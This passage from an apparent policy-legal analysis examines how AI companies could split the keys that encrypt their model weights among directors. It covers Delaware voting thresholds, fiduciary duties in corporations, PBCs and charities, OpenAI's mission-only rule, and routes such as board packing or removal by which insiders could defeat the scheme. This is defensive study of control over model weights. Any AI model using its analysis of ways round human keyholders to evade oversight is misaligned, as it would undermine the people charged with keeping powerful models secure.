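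Section 141(d) offers another method, which is to let a charter give some directors more votes than others, either in general or on a particular matter. Suppose the charter of a company with a nine-member board gives the director with the most expertise in AI safety eight votes on exports and every other director one. If all nine attend, there are 16 votes and a motion needs nine, so the other eight directors cannot pass it without the expert.

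However, extra votes also make it easier for the expert to get proposals approved. With everybody present, the expert needs only one ally to authorise an export. If one colleague is away, there are 15 votes in the room and the expert's eight are a majority. Extra votes also can't give two directors separate vetoes under simple majority voting, because each would need at least half of all the votes, which would leave none for the other seven. A company that wants several independent vetoes would do better to require a larger majority.

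The opening words of section 141 provide a third option, which is for the charter to transfer powers from the board to other people, along with the duties that come with them. A charter could require approval from a set number of named keyholders before any export, and each keyholder could refuse for their own reasons. This would match a discretionary key share most closely, and the keyholders could include people who are not directors.

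Whichever method a company chooses, it should be careful about giving some directors more power than others in any document that ranks below the charter. Sempermed USA, which sold surgical gloves, had eight directors, and two of its stockholders elected four each. A bylaw gave the chairman a second vote to break ties, and in January 2015 he used it to approve a royalty that the company would pay to the stockholder that had elected him. A director from the other side sued. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, Laster (2015) pointed out that section 141(d) refers only to the charter when it allows unequal votes, and he found a "colorable claim" that the bylaw was void. He was deciding only whether the argument was serious enough to go forward and how quickly to hear the case, and he ordered a trial in roughly 90 to 120 days.

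If an AI company used only a security policy to give discretionary shares to four of its nine directors, the other five might raise a similar challenge. The company could reply that a share is a security measure and not a vote. That argument is reasonable for bound keyholders, who only confirm what the board has decided, but much less convincing for keyholders who can overrule the board.

Even a veto in the charter would not entitle a director to refuse for just any reason. In the Sempermed case, Laster quoted the legal scholar Adolf Berle's principle that courts ask first whether the people who acted had the power to do so, and then whether they used it fairly. By the time the Market Basket case came to trial, nobody disputed that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Demoulas, only their motives for doing so. Laster deferred to them because they had acted in good faith and for rational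 reasons. A keyholder could expect similar treatment for refusing an export because a safety test had gone badly, but not for refusing until the company placed an order with the keyholder's own firm. In less clear cases, whether a court would defer would depend partly on whose interests the director has a duty to serve.

### Nine directors, two of them executives

Suppose a board has two executives and seven outside directors, and each of the nine holds one key share. The table compares three thresholds.

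| Threshold | Smallest group that can unlock | Smallest group that can block | Outside directors the two executives need to unlock | Outside directors the two executives need to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

With a threshold of three, two executives who want to unlock the weights need only one outside director to join them, so all seven outside directors would have to refuse to stop them. The board could vote six to three against an export, and the three who lost the vote could carry it out anyway. That would clearly breach the board's decision, but the weights might already be on somebody else's computers by the time the other directors found out.

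A threshold of seven has the opposite problem, because three directors could block an export that the board had approved by six votes to three. The two executives cannot block a request by themselves, but they can with one outside director. They need five of the seven outside directors to unlock the weights, although all seven together could unlock them without either executive. Raising the threshold to eight would let the two executives block any request by themselves.

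Even a threshold of five, a majority of the nine directors, can produce a different result from a majority vote when directors are absent. Five directors make a quorum, and if only five attend, three can pass a valid resolution. Those three would still need two more signatures to meet the threshold. An absent keyholder has the same effect as one who refuses to sign, whereas absence from a meeting can reduce the number of votes a motion needs.

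Directors who missed the meeting or voted against exporting the weights may have to sign for the export to go ahead. If they can refuse, the company has in effect replaced its ordinary voting rule with a stricter one. This is a good reason to require keyholders to follow the board's vote if the threshold is only meant to enforce the board's decisions. A company that wants the stricter rule should put it in the charter, so that if an export needs seven signatures, it also needs seven votes.

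Keeping the executives out of the scheme may matter as much as the threshold. If the two executives hold shares and the threshold is five, they need only three of the seven outside directors to unlock the weights. If only the outside directors hold shares and the threshold is four, unlocking the weights requires a majority of them. The executives can still argue and vote for an export at the board meeting.

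### Arm China and the company seal

A dispute at Arm China shows how long someone can keep control of a company after its board votes to remove them. Arm China is a joint venture set up by the British chip designer Arm, which owned 49 per cent of it in 2020. Investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu owned the rest, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture*. On 4 June 2020 the venture's board voted to remove Allen Wu, its chairman and chief executive. Arm and Hopu said complaints from a whistle-blower and employees had led to an investigation, which found that he had put shareholders' interests at risk. Wu denied having a conflict of interest, according to PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage*.

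Wu refused to leave. He was still the company's registered legal representative and still had its seal, or chop, a stamp that authorises a Chinese company's official documents. Caixin Global (2020) reported that control of the seal would let him block changes to the company's registration, and the board needed to change the registration to replace him.

Wu had a legal argument as well as the seal. On 10 June Arm China, which he was still running, stated that the vote had no legal basis because the board had not convened its meeting correctly, Yicai Global reported. Fogel won in Delaware with a similar argument. People who dealt with Arm China therefore had to choose between two sides that each claimed to be in charge, and only Wu could back his claim with the official stamp. Because authority itself was disputed, the case was not simply a contest between one side with authority and another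 with the seal.

Che reported in the South China Morning Post that Arm said the board was working with the Chinese government to resolve the dispute. Resolving it took nearly two years, during which Arm China could not make major changes to its business, according to The Wire China. City A.M.'s *Arm and Softbank move to oust renegade China boss*, citing Bloomberg, reported that in 2022 the board obtained the authorities' backing and documents that would allow it to get a new seal within days. On 29 April, Arm (2022) and the other majority owners announced that the board had voted unanimously to appoint two new chief executives, Renchen Liu and Eric Chen, and that officials in Shenzhen had registered Liu as the legal representative. TechNode (2022) observed that this removed a major obstacle to Arm's plan to go public. Wu kept about 17 per cent of Arm China and continued the dispute in court.

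Wu's case supports the claim that possession can defeat a board for a long time, but a director with one key share would be in a much weaker position. Wu could use the seal without anyone else's help, so he could act in the company's name as well as obstruct others. A director with one share in a 5-of-9 scheme can't unlock the weights alone or stop five other holders from unlocking them. Wu is more comparable to a chief executive who has collected enough shares to use the key alone, or to a keyholder in a scheme that requires every share, who can block access by refusing.

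In another respect, a group of keyholders could be harder to defeat than Wu was. A seal works because officials and other companies accept it, so the authorities could end its power by recognising a new one. Encryption doesn't depend on recognition, so if enough keyholders withheld their pieces of a split key to prevent its reconstruction, and there were no other copy of the weights or the key, no government office could issue a replacement. A court could order the directors to cooperate and punish them if they refused, but it could not reconstruct the key itself.

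Wu also ran the company, an advantage no outside director has. Market Basket's earlier history suggests how powerful that advantage can be even without a seal. Laster found that when a previous board dismissed Demoulas in 2014, he led a walkout by employees and a boycott by customers, and all the stores eventually closed. Within weeks, the relatives who had backed his dismissal agreed to sell their stake to him and his sisters for $1.6 billion, and he got his job back. A popular chief executive of an AI company might have similar support among the staff, including the engineers who can access working copies of the weights without a keyholder.

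## Whose interests directors must serve

Whether a director does the job well by refusing to unlock a model's weights depends on whose interests the director must serve. Directors of ordinary corporations, public benefit corporations (PBCs) and charities all owe duties of care and loyalty, but the three legal forms differ in who benefits from those duties and who can sue to enforce them. The law usually leaves a keyholder free to approve or refuse a request, though, and the people a misused model would hurt cannot challenge either decision.

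### Care, loyalty and the ordinary corporation

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before making a decision and to give it proper attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the people or the purpose they serve, not for themselves or whoever put them on the board. A keyholder who approves an export of weights without reading the request has probably breached the duty of care. If she approves it because the recipient has promised her a job, she has breached the duty of loyalty.

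Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and they can consider other people's interests only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). A director may therefore refuse an export because a theft would ruin the company, but not purely because the theft would hurt strangers.

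In practice, a director who worries about people outside the company can usually find a business reason to protect them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. The rule would protect directors who turned down a lucrative export because they feared lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers' trust, and it would equally protect directors who approved the export.

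When stockholders sue on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company. They normally have to ask the board to bring the case first, or show why asking would be pointless. Even if the stockholders win, the directors may not have to pay, because Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporate statute allows a charter to excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Large companies' charters commonly do so. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. A director who carelessly signed a fraudulent request for the weights would be more likely to lose her board seat than to pay damages.

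A company can also move its legal home to a state where directors face less risk. Stockholders of a company controlled by Gregory Maffei challenged its move from Delaware to Nevada, arguing that he and the directors would gain from Nevada's more permissive law. According to the law firm Morris James (2026), a lower court accepted this theory, but Delaware's Supreme Court reversed. It held that, on the facts alleged, the move did not give them a material benefit that other stockholders did not share.

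### Public benefit corporations

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance stockholders' interests against the public's, a duty that sets PBCs such as Anthropic and OpenAI Group apart. Section 362 requires the charter to identify at least one public benefit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

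The statute has no formula for balancing these interests. A director can refuse an export because it would endanger the public, and can record that reason in the minutes without adding a business one. But another director who considers the revenue more important can approve the same export.

Suing directors over bad balancing is harder than suing them over most other breaches. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person is affected by the company's conduct or has an interest in the public benefit. Somebody harmed by a stolen model therefore could not sue the directors for giving safety too little weight. Under section 367, only stockholders who own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares, alone or together, can bring such a suit. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a smaller stake is enough if it is worth at least $2 million.

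The difference would be very large for OpenAI. Not For Private Gain puts the company's valuation at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 2 per cent stake would have been worth about $17 billion. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, after which a few safety-minded investors could buy enough stock to sue. The 2 per cent rule appears to apply only to suits about how directors balance interests, so it should not stop a small stockholder from suing over a director who sold a key share.

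A stockholder who gets to court faces a statutory version of the business judgment rule. Section 365(b) treats a director as having met her duties if her decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Section 365(c) adds that, if directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purpose of limiting their liability, unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore also excuse such directors from paying damages for bad balancing.

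Delaware's Court of Chancery considered these sections in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. According to Greco and Guarnera, MPower Financing, a student-loan PBC, was running short of cash in early 2025, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that would raise their combined stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal. Other stockholders sued. The court held that directors selling control of a PBC, unlike those of an ordinary corporation, do not have to seek the highest price, because they have to balance other interests against it.

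The court dismissed the case under section 365(b). The stockholders had accepted that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only its search for a better offer, not any failure to consider students or the public. The court also left open whether it might examine the balancing more strictly in a sale of control. So the ruling does not settle what would happen to a board that gave safety no weight.

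In a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice" and noted that no reported case had enforced one. The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* were complaining about money, so that case is not a counterexample. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars doubt the PBC form adds much, because directors of ordinary corporations already have wide freedom to consider people other than stockholders. The form mainly helps a keyholder by letting her be candid about why she refused.

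### Charitable nonprofits

A charity has no stockholders and nobody is entitled to its profits, so its directors owe their duties to its purposes. Money still matters, because a charity without it achieves little. But the purposes come first in every decision, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) only have to weigh the public benefit alongside other interests.

Usually only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue a charity's directors for breach of duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. This protects a cautious board from suits by stockholders whom its caution cost money, but it also makes enforcement depend heavily on one public office, which has many other duties and may not hear about a problem. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue OpenAI if she had to, and that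 her office and California's would monitor it quarterly.

Directors of a charity face little more legal risk than directors of a business. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court judged directors of a charitable corporation by corporate standards rather than the stricter ones for trustees. Courts would therefore give a charity board's honest and careful decision about weights similar deference to a business board's. Charities can also limit directors' liability and insure them, and some laws shield unpaid volunteers from liability for ordinary carelessness.

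A charity's purpose may also be too broad to guide its directors on a particular request. Two directors who want AI to benefit humanity could disagree about whether giving a model to an army would help. A court would be reluctant to decide which of them was right.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation controlled by a charity, so its directors would normally have to balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests and other interests. But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company's charter to make an exception for safety and security issues, on which directors may consider only the mission. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity.

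The exception changes which interests directors may consider. Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025 that voting control by the charity would not change this by itself. A PBC director elected by a charity has the same duty to balance interests as one elected by investors. If the charity dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would face the same circumstances and might feel bound to make the same choice.

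Access to the weights would probably count as a safety and security issue. RAND and OpenAI both treat the protection of weights as a security problem. OpenAI's list of safeguards for Astra, which Not For Private Gain quotes, includes "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", so the company would have trouble arguing that deciding who can decrypt the weights is not a security issue.

The agreement applies the mission-only rule to all actions and decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role. If those members held the key shares as part of their committee work, the rule would almost certainly cover each approval or refusal, whatever the reason for the request.

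The directors' duty is less clear when the company can describe a decision as commercial. A board might approve a loan or government contract on business grounds, then treat copying the weights as a routine step in carrying it out. The committee's approval right covers the safety and security of "model development and deployment", and storing an unused copy in a lender's vault is arguably neither. The unpublished contract behind that right might settle whether it applies. The sensible reading is that the board can judge a contract's price on commercial grounds but must judge the release of the weights on the mission alone.

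The rule clearly stops directors from approving an export to make stockholders richer. It is less clear whether they could approve one because OpenAI needs the revenue to carry out its mission. They might argue that profit is a means to the mission, much as directors of an ordinary corporation can justify safety as a means to profit.

They might also point to OpenAI's tax filings. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in them had changed six times over nine filings and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. That change should not matter much in law, because the agreement with California relies on the mission in the charity's founding certificate, not the tax form. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of the technology.

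OpenAI cannot easily drop the rule. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) places the rule in Article III of the company's charter. The agreement requires the charity's written approval for any change to that article, and it ends only if both California and OpenAI consent. Enforcing the rule is more difficult, and three parties could do it.

California's attorney general can take a dispute under the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Both attorneys general can also act against the charity's directors. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if those directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They would reach the company's directors through the charity because attorneys general are the main regulators of charities but not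 of PBCs.

The charity could also sue as a stockholder. It received about 26 per cent of the company in the restructuring, so even after some dilution it would hold far more than the 2 per cent that section 367 requires. Section 367 might not apply, however, because it covers suits about balancing and this rule forbids balancing. Also, as of September 2026, nine of the charity's ten directors sat on the company's board, by Not For Private Gain's count. Most of them would have to authorise a suit about a board on which they served.

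The company's other investors might also be able to sue, but winning would usually reduce their own company's earnings. The mission is meant to benefit the public, but members of the public have no evident right to enforce the agreement.

If OpenAI gave key shares to directors, those who serve only the charity would have the clearest duty, because they must put the mission first on every subject. Only two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are in this position. With a threshold of three, every approval would therefore need at least one director with duties to both organisations. The agreement requires such directors to train annually on their separate duties.

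Even the charity has a financial interest in the share price. Not For Private Gain notes that the charity holds a warrant, a right to receive more stock, which pays out if the company's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years. It warns that the warrant could tilt the safety committee towards speed. The warrant would benefit the charity and not the directors personally, but a director could sincerely conclude that a richer charity would do more good, and approve a riskier release for that reason.

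### Four requests for the weights

The table shows what directors' duties would probably allow in four cases, assuming the directors have no personal conflict of interest, have informed themselves, and are free to refuse under the terms of their key shares. No court has decided any of these cases.

| Request | Ordinary corporation | PBC | Charitable nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profitable government contract for a model without safeguards | May approve or refuse, for a business reason | May approve or refuse after balancing | May approve only if it serves the purpose |
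| A copy of the weights as security for a loan | May approve or refuse, for a business reason | May approve or refuse after balancing | May approve only if the loan serves the purpose and justifies the risk |
| Sole emergency access for the chief executive | Not forbidden, but hard to justify | Not forbidden, but hard to justify | Not forbidden, but hard to justify |
| A lawful state order | Must comply, after any legal challenge | Must comply, after any legal challenge | Must comply, after any legal challenge |

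The government contract produces the biggest difference between the forms. If a defence ministry offered $2 billion a year for a model that will carry out any instruction, and wanted the weights on its own servers, the directors of an ordinary corporation could still refuse. They might decide that the ministry's servers are badly protected, or that staff and customers would leave. Their refusal would be harder to defend if their minutes recorded that the contract was good for stockholders and that they had refused it for the sake of everybody else. The directors of a PBC could refuse for that reason and record it in their minutes.

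A charity's directors would have to ask whether supplying the model served the charity's purpose, and they could honestly answer yes if they thought the ministry would use it to protect people. OpenAI's directors could use the same argument under the mission-only rule, though they could not count the stockholders' share of the $2 billion. OpenAI agreed to a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the safety committee reviewed it. The contract did not necessarily involve weights or a model without safeguards.

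In the second case, an investor will lend the company money only if it receives a copy of the weights. Lenders take security so they can sell it if the borrower stops paying, and they usually don't need to possess it before then, as with a mortgaged house. With a readable copy, the lender could run the model, or a thief could steal it from the lender, even while the company was making every payment. Directors could instead offer an encrypted copy and agree on the conditions under which keyholders would unlock it after a default.

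If the lender refused and the company was about to run out of money, the directors of an ordinary corporation could defend handing over a readable copy. They could also defend withholding it, because a leak might destroy the value of the company's main asset. In either case, they would do well to follow the MPower committee's method of using independent directors, hiring their own advisers and making a real search for other lenders. A director who worked for the lender should stay out of the decision. If the scheme required every keyholder's signature, the company would first have to replace that director's share or lower the threshold.

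It would be hard to argue that sending a readable copy of the model weights outside OpenAI is not a security issue. The California Attorney General's agreement separately requires the charity's written approval for a sale of the company's material assets, but it does not mention using them as collateral for a loan. Because the company would keep the original after giving a lender a copy, it might also argue that it had sold nothing.

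Granting the chief executive's request would defeat the purpose of splitting the key, but none of the three forms forbids a board from doing so. Boards already delegate most decisions to chief executives, and the request might have a legitimate reason, such as restoring a damaged model while the directors are asleep. The business judgment rule or its equivalent would probably protect a board that considered the request carefully. But careful directors would notice that a few standby keyholders could handle the same emergency, and that stockholders, the public and the charity would all lose if the chief executive stole the weights or gave in to a threat. Nobody's interests require one person to hold the whole key, so the duty to stockholders gives directors as good a reason to refuse as the duty to humanity does.

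Directors have the least discretion when they receive a lawful state order, such as a court's warrant for a copy of the weights or a demand from a regulator with the power to inspect them. Directors of all three kinds of organisation should first check that the order is genuine and legally binding, not an official's request for voluntary help. They can then ask a court to cancel or narrow it. If the challenge fails, they have to comply, and neither a duty to stockholders nor OpenAI's mission-only rule permits them to break the law.

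Key shares may fail to prevent the kind of coup that Forethought describes, because a leader trying to seize power might first obtain an order that is valid on its face. A keyholder could still withhold her signature, but she would be acting on conscience and risking punishment, without the support of company law.

### Are directors who serve stockholders unsafe keyholders?

Directors of an ordinary corporation must serve the stockholders, and some dangerous uses of a model are profitable. The business judgment rule gives directors room to refuse those uses, so the case against directors as key holders is too strong if it concludes that they will sometimes have a duty to unlock the weights for one. But although their duty to stockholders seldom requires them to approve a dangerous use, it may still allow them to do so when the public would lose far more than the stockholders gain.

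Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn $5 billion by exporting a model, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the export leads to a disaster that bankrupts the company and does $2 trillion of damage to other people. The stockholders' expected loss is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so on average they come out $4 billion ahead. Everybody else's expected loss is $20 billion. Stockholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, however great the damage, so directors who thought only of them could rationally approve the export. Directors of a PBC would have to weigh the $20 billion as well, and directors under a mission-only rule would need to find benefits to humanity that outweighed it.

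One of three objections to calling the stockholders' directors unsafe is that they must obey the law, even if breaking it would be profitable. Delaware courts treat knowingly making a company break the law for profit as disloyal, and a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it. Directors therefore may not approve an illegal export of weights or help somebody commit a crime with them. This duty does not prohibit uses that are dangerous but legal, and laws on AI are new and incomplete.

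Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. In a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings serious problems to their attention. A board breaches this duty if it has no such system, or if it has one and knowingly ignores what it learns. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

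Security is at least as central to an AI company as hygiene is to an ice-cream maker. A board that gave its chief executive sole access to the weights after ignoring repeated warnings about him might face a *Caremark* suit, and the breach would count as disloyalty, so the charter could not excuse the directors from paying damages. But such suits are hard to win, because stockholders have to show bad faith, not just poor supervision, and judges have been reluctant to extend the duty of oversight from breaches of the law to ordinary business risks. A board that studied a lawful but dangerous contract and signed it would probably not be liable.

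The third objection is that misuse of a model usually damages the company. A thief gets for nothing what the company paid to train, and a public disaster could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. This objection is convincing for theft, or for a chief executive's attempt to take the weights for himself, because stockholders and the public want the same thing in those cases. It fails in the $5 billion example, which already includes the complete loss of the company.

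The legal duty may not be the main source of pressure on directors to favour profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that boards do so partly because they wrongly believe the law requires it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on their theory but gives more weight to pressure from employees and suppliers who have a stake in an AI company's future profits. The company depends on scarce researchers and on large technology firms' resources, so both groups can put pressure even on a board that owes stockholders nothing, as OpenAI's employees and suppliers did in November 2023. Changing the legal form would correct the mistaken belief but leave employees and suppliers with the same stakes.

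Directors who must serve stockholders are therefore reasonable choices to hold key shares as a protection against theft, but they are poorly suited to blocking a dangerous use of the weights that is lawful and profitable. Directors of a public benefit corporation have better grounds for refusing such a use, though hardly anyone can make them refuse it. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission is much stricter as written, and public officials back it.

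However, courts mostly enforce all of these duties after the event. The ruling on MPower's early 2025 rescue, for example, came in July 2026. A court can award damages for a bad loan, but it cannot recover every copy of a set of weights. It could forbid an export beforehand only if somebody with the right to sue knew about the request, and requests for weights are usually secret. OpenAI's agreement with California provides for quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and 21 days' notice of changes such as a new controlling owner. It does not require notice of a copy of the weights, which the company could make and send within a day.

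## Who can replace the directors

A director may lose her seat for refusing to unlock a model's weights, even if her duties require her to refuse. If every board seat carries a key share, the people who fill the seats also choose the keyholders. When a board has n members and unlocking the weights takes k shares, someone who can fill k seats can look for directors willing to unlock them, and someone who can fill n − k + 1 seats can look for directors who will keep them locked. On a seven-member board with a threshold of four, either requires filling four seats.

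A new director owes the same duties as the one she replaced, and she may also refuse. But whoever replaced the first director can usually keep replacing directors until one agrees. Something similar happened in October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office that evening, and the next official in line carried out the order.

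### Four routes to a new board

The most direct route is a vote to remove a director. Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporate statute, the holders of a majority of the stock that votes for directors can remove any or all of them, with or without cause. Courts have generally reserved "cause" for serious misconduct, such as stealing from the company, and they expect the director to have a chance to answer the charge. A director who refused an export because she thought it dangerous has probably not given cause, though a bound keyholder who defied a valid resolution might have.

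The distinction protects a director only where voters need cause to remove her. The main example is a staggered board, whose members' terms end in different years. Stockholders can remove its directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can't remove a fellow director, however large their majority. A charity's rules can give directors that power, and OpenAI's nonprofit board used it to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

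How quickly directors can be removed depends on whether the stockholders have to meet. Unless the charter forbids it, Section 228 lets holders of enough votes act by signing a written consent, without calling a meeting or giving advance notice. At a private company, one person with a majority of the votes could replace the whole board in an afternoon. At a listed company, federal rules generally require the other stockholders to receive a written explanation at least 20 days before the change takes effect. If the charter forbids written consents, the stockholders have to meet. Delaware requires at least 10 days' notice of a meeting, and a listed company usually takes a month or two to prepare one.

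A controlling stockholder still has to complete the paperwork. In *Espinoza v. Zuckerberg* (2015), Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled about 61 per cent of Facebook's votes, had stated under oath that he agreed with the directors' pay. Delaware's Court of Chancery decided that this was not valid approval, because he had neither voted at a meeting nor signed a proper consent. A security team should therefore ask for the signed consent before it changes a list of keyholders, even if everyone knows what the controlling stockholder wants.

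A company can also wait for a director's term to end and leave her off the list of candidates. Nobody has to accuse her of anything or vote against her, and outsiders may learn only that she is not standing again. A committee of directors usually draws up the list, so its membership matters. With annual elections, this route takes up to a year. On a staggered board of seven, elected in groups of two, two and three, replacing a majority takes two elections. A keyholder may be influenced much sooner, because if she wants another term she has a reason to be agreeable during this one.

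Adding seats can change the majority without removing anyone. Unless the charter fixes the number of directors, the bylaws set it or say how to set it, and many companies let the board decide. Under section 223, the directors in office can then fill the new seats, unless the charter or bylaws say otherwise. A board that can both create seats and fill them can add a director the same day it decides to. A stockholder who controls the vote can often add directors too, by amending the bylaws and electing people to the new seats. Section 223 also covers vacancies, so when a director leaves, the remaining directors normally choose the successor.

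The last route is to pressure a director into resigning. A resignation needs no vote and takes effect when the director sends notice, unless she names a later date. A charter can block or slow the other routes, but it cannot stop a director from resigning. The pressure can come from people who have no vote. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned, Fortune (2023) reported, although the company's investors could not vote directors out. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

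Three of the four routes can therefore work within days, while refusing to renominate a director normally takes months. Section 225 allows a director or stockholder to ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly sits on the board, and the court often orders the company to avoid unusual transactions while it decides. But if new directors receive key shares at once, the board could export the weights within hours, before anyone has gone to court. A company could make new directors wait 30 days for a share, which would give a judge time to hear an objection.

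### Adding four allies to a board of seven

Suppose seven directors each hold a key share and any four can unlock the weights. The chief executive wants to export a model, but none of the seven will help. He persuades a friendly controlling stockholder to add four seats and fill them with his allies, and each new director receives a share.

| Board and threshold | Smallest group that can unlock | Smallest group that can block | Can the four newcomers unlock alone? | Can the seven original directors block alone? |
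|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 directors, k = 4 | 4 | 4 | Not yet on the board | Yes |
| 11 directors, k = 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes | No |
| 11 directors, k = 6 | 6 | 6 | No, they need two others | Yes |

If k, the number of shares needed to unlock the weights, stays at four, the four new directors can unlock them by themselves. The seven original directors have a majority of the eleven votes and could pass a resolution against the export, but they can't prevent the unlocking by withholding their shares, because that would take eight directors.

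If k is raised to six, the newcomers need two of the original directors to unlock the weights, while any six of the original seven can unlock them without a newcomer. The change takes more work if the company has split the key itself. Four more shares under the old threshold are easy to produce, but a threshold of six requires a new curve and a new share for every director.

Even then, the higher threshold works only because the chief executive had no friends on the original board. If he and one other executive were among the seven, the four newcomers would bring his side to six. In general, if s of n directors already support him and he adds m allies, his side has s + m members out of n + m. He has a majority when

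s + m > (n + m) / 2, which simplifies to m > n − 2s

On a board of seven, he needs eight new seats if he starts with no supporters, six if he starts with one, four with two, and two with three. A majority threshold therefore limits packing (adding seats to change who has control) but does not prevent it. A limit on board size in the charter would do more to prevent it.

In December 1987 Blasius Industries, an investor with about 9 per cent of a mining company called Atlas, tried to win a majority on Atlas's board by adding eight seats. It proposed to enlarge the board from seven to fifteen, the most that the charter allowed, and to elect eight people of its own by written consent. Atlas's directors held an emergency meeting by telephone the next day, added two seats and filled them. Blasius could then elect at most six people, too few for a majority. In 1988 the Court of Chancery accepted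 that the board had acted in good faith, but set aside the two appointments because the board had made them mainly to stop stockholders from electing a majority. The decision came about seven months after the telephone meeting, and an export of model weights during a delay like that would be irreversible.

Packing the board helps a stockholder who controls the vote but has too few allies among the directors. It also helps a board majority that is too small to meet the threshold. If four of seven directors want an export and the threshold is four shares, they already have enough. If the threshold is six, they can vote to add two seats and fill them with allies. Together they would then hold six of the nine shares, which is enough if the threshold stays at six.

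The company could prevent this by defining the threshold as a fraction of the shares instead of a fixed number. Six-sevenths of nine is 7.7, which rounds up to eight, so the four directors and the two newcomers would be two shares short. They would have to add 14 seats to succeed, making a board of 21 with a threshold of 18. The other solution is to separate shares from board seats, so that a new director gets a share only if somebody outside the dispute approves it.

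Boards also grow for ordinary business reasons. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointment of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both of OpenAI's boards as preparation for a stock-market listing. If each director had held a key share and the number of shares needed to unlock the weights had been fixed, the appointments would have unintentionally made it easier to unlock the weights and harder for directors to block their unlocking.

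### Five boards and their electors

A keyholder's risk of being replaced through these routes depends on who has the votes. The table compares five developers of frontier models. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic are as of autumn 2026. The rows for Alphabet and Meta show the boards as of their 2025 annual meetings, so the number of directors may have changed since.

| Company | Legal entity | Directors | Executives among them | Who elects and removes the board | Controlling stockholder |
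|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation | 9 | Sam Altman | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation, through Class N stock |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | 7 | Dario and Daniela Amodei | A trust for four seats, stockholders for three | The trust for most seats, seven founders for other votes |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Delaware corporation | 10 | Sundar Pichai | Stockholders, every year | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
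| Meta | Delaware corporation | 15 | Mark Zuckerberg | Stockholders, every year | Zuckerberg, with about 61 per cent of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Unconfirmed | Elon Musk at SpaceX | SpaceX for any board of xAI's own, stockholders for SpaceX's | Apparently Musk |

Meta has the simplest arrangement because Zuckerberg, its chief executive, can decide every director election by himself. He does not have to wait for a meeting, since Meta's charter lets stockholders act by written consent as long as his class of stock carries most of the votes. Even if all 14 other directors held key shares, he could replace every one of them.

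At Alphabet, Google's founders, Page and Brin, together have slightly more than half of the votes and sit on the board, but Pichai runs the company. Pichai can't vote out a director who refuses him. The founders can if they agree, but only at a meeting, because Alphabet's stockholders may not act by written consent. Key shares held by Alphabet's outside directors would therefore be a fairly good check on Pichai but a poor one on the founders.

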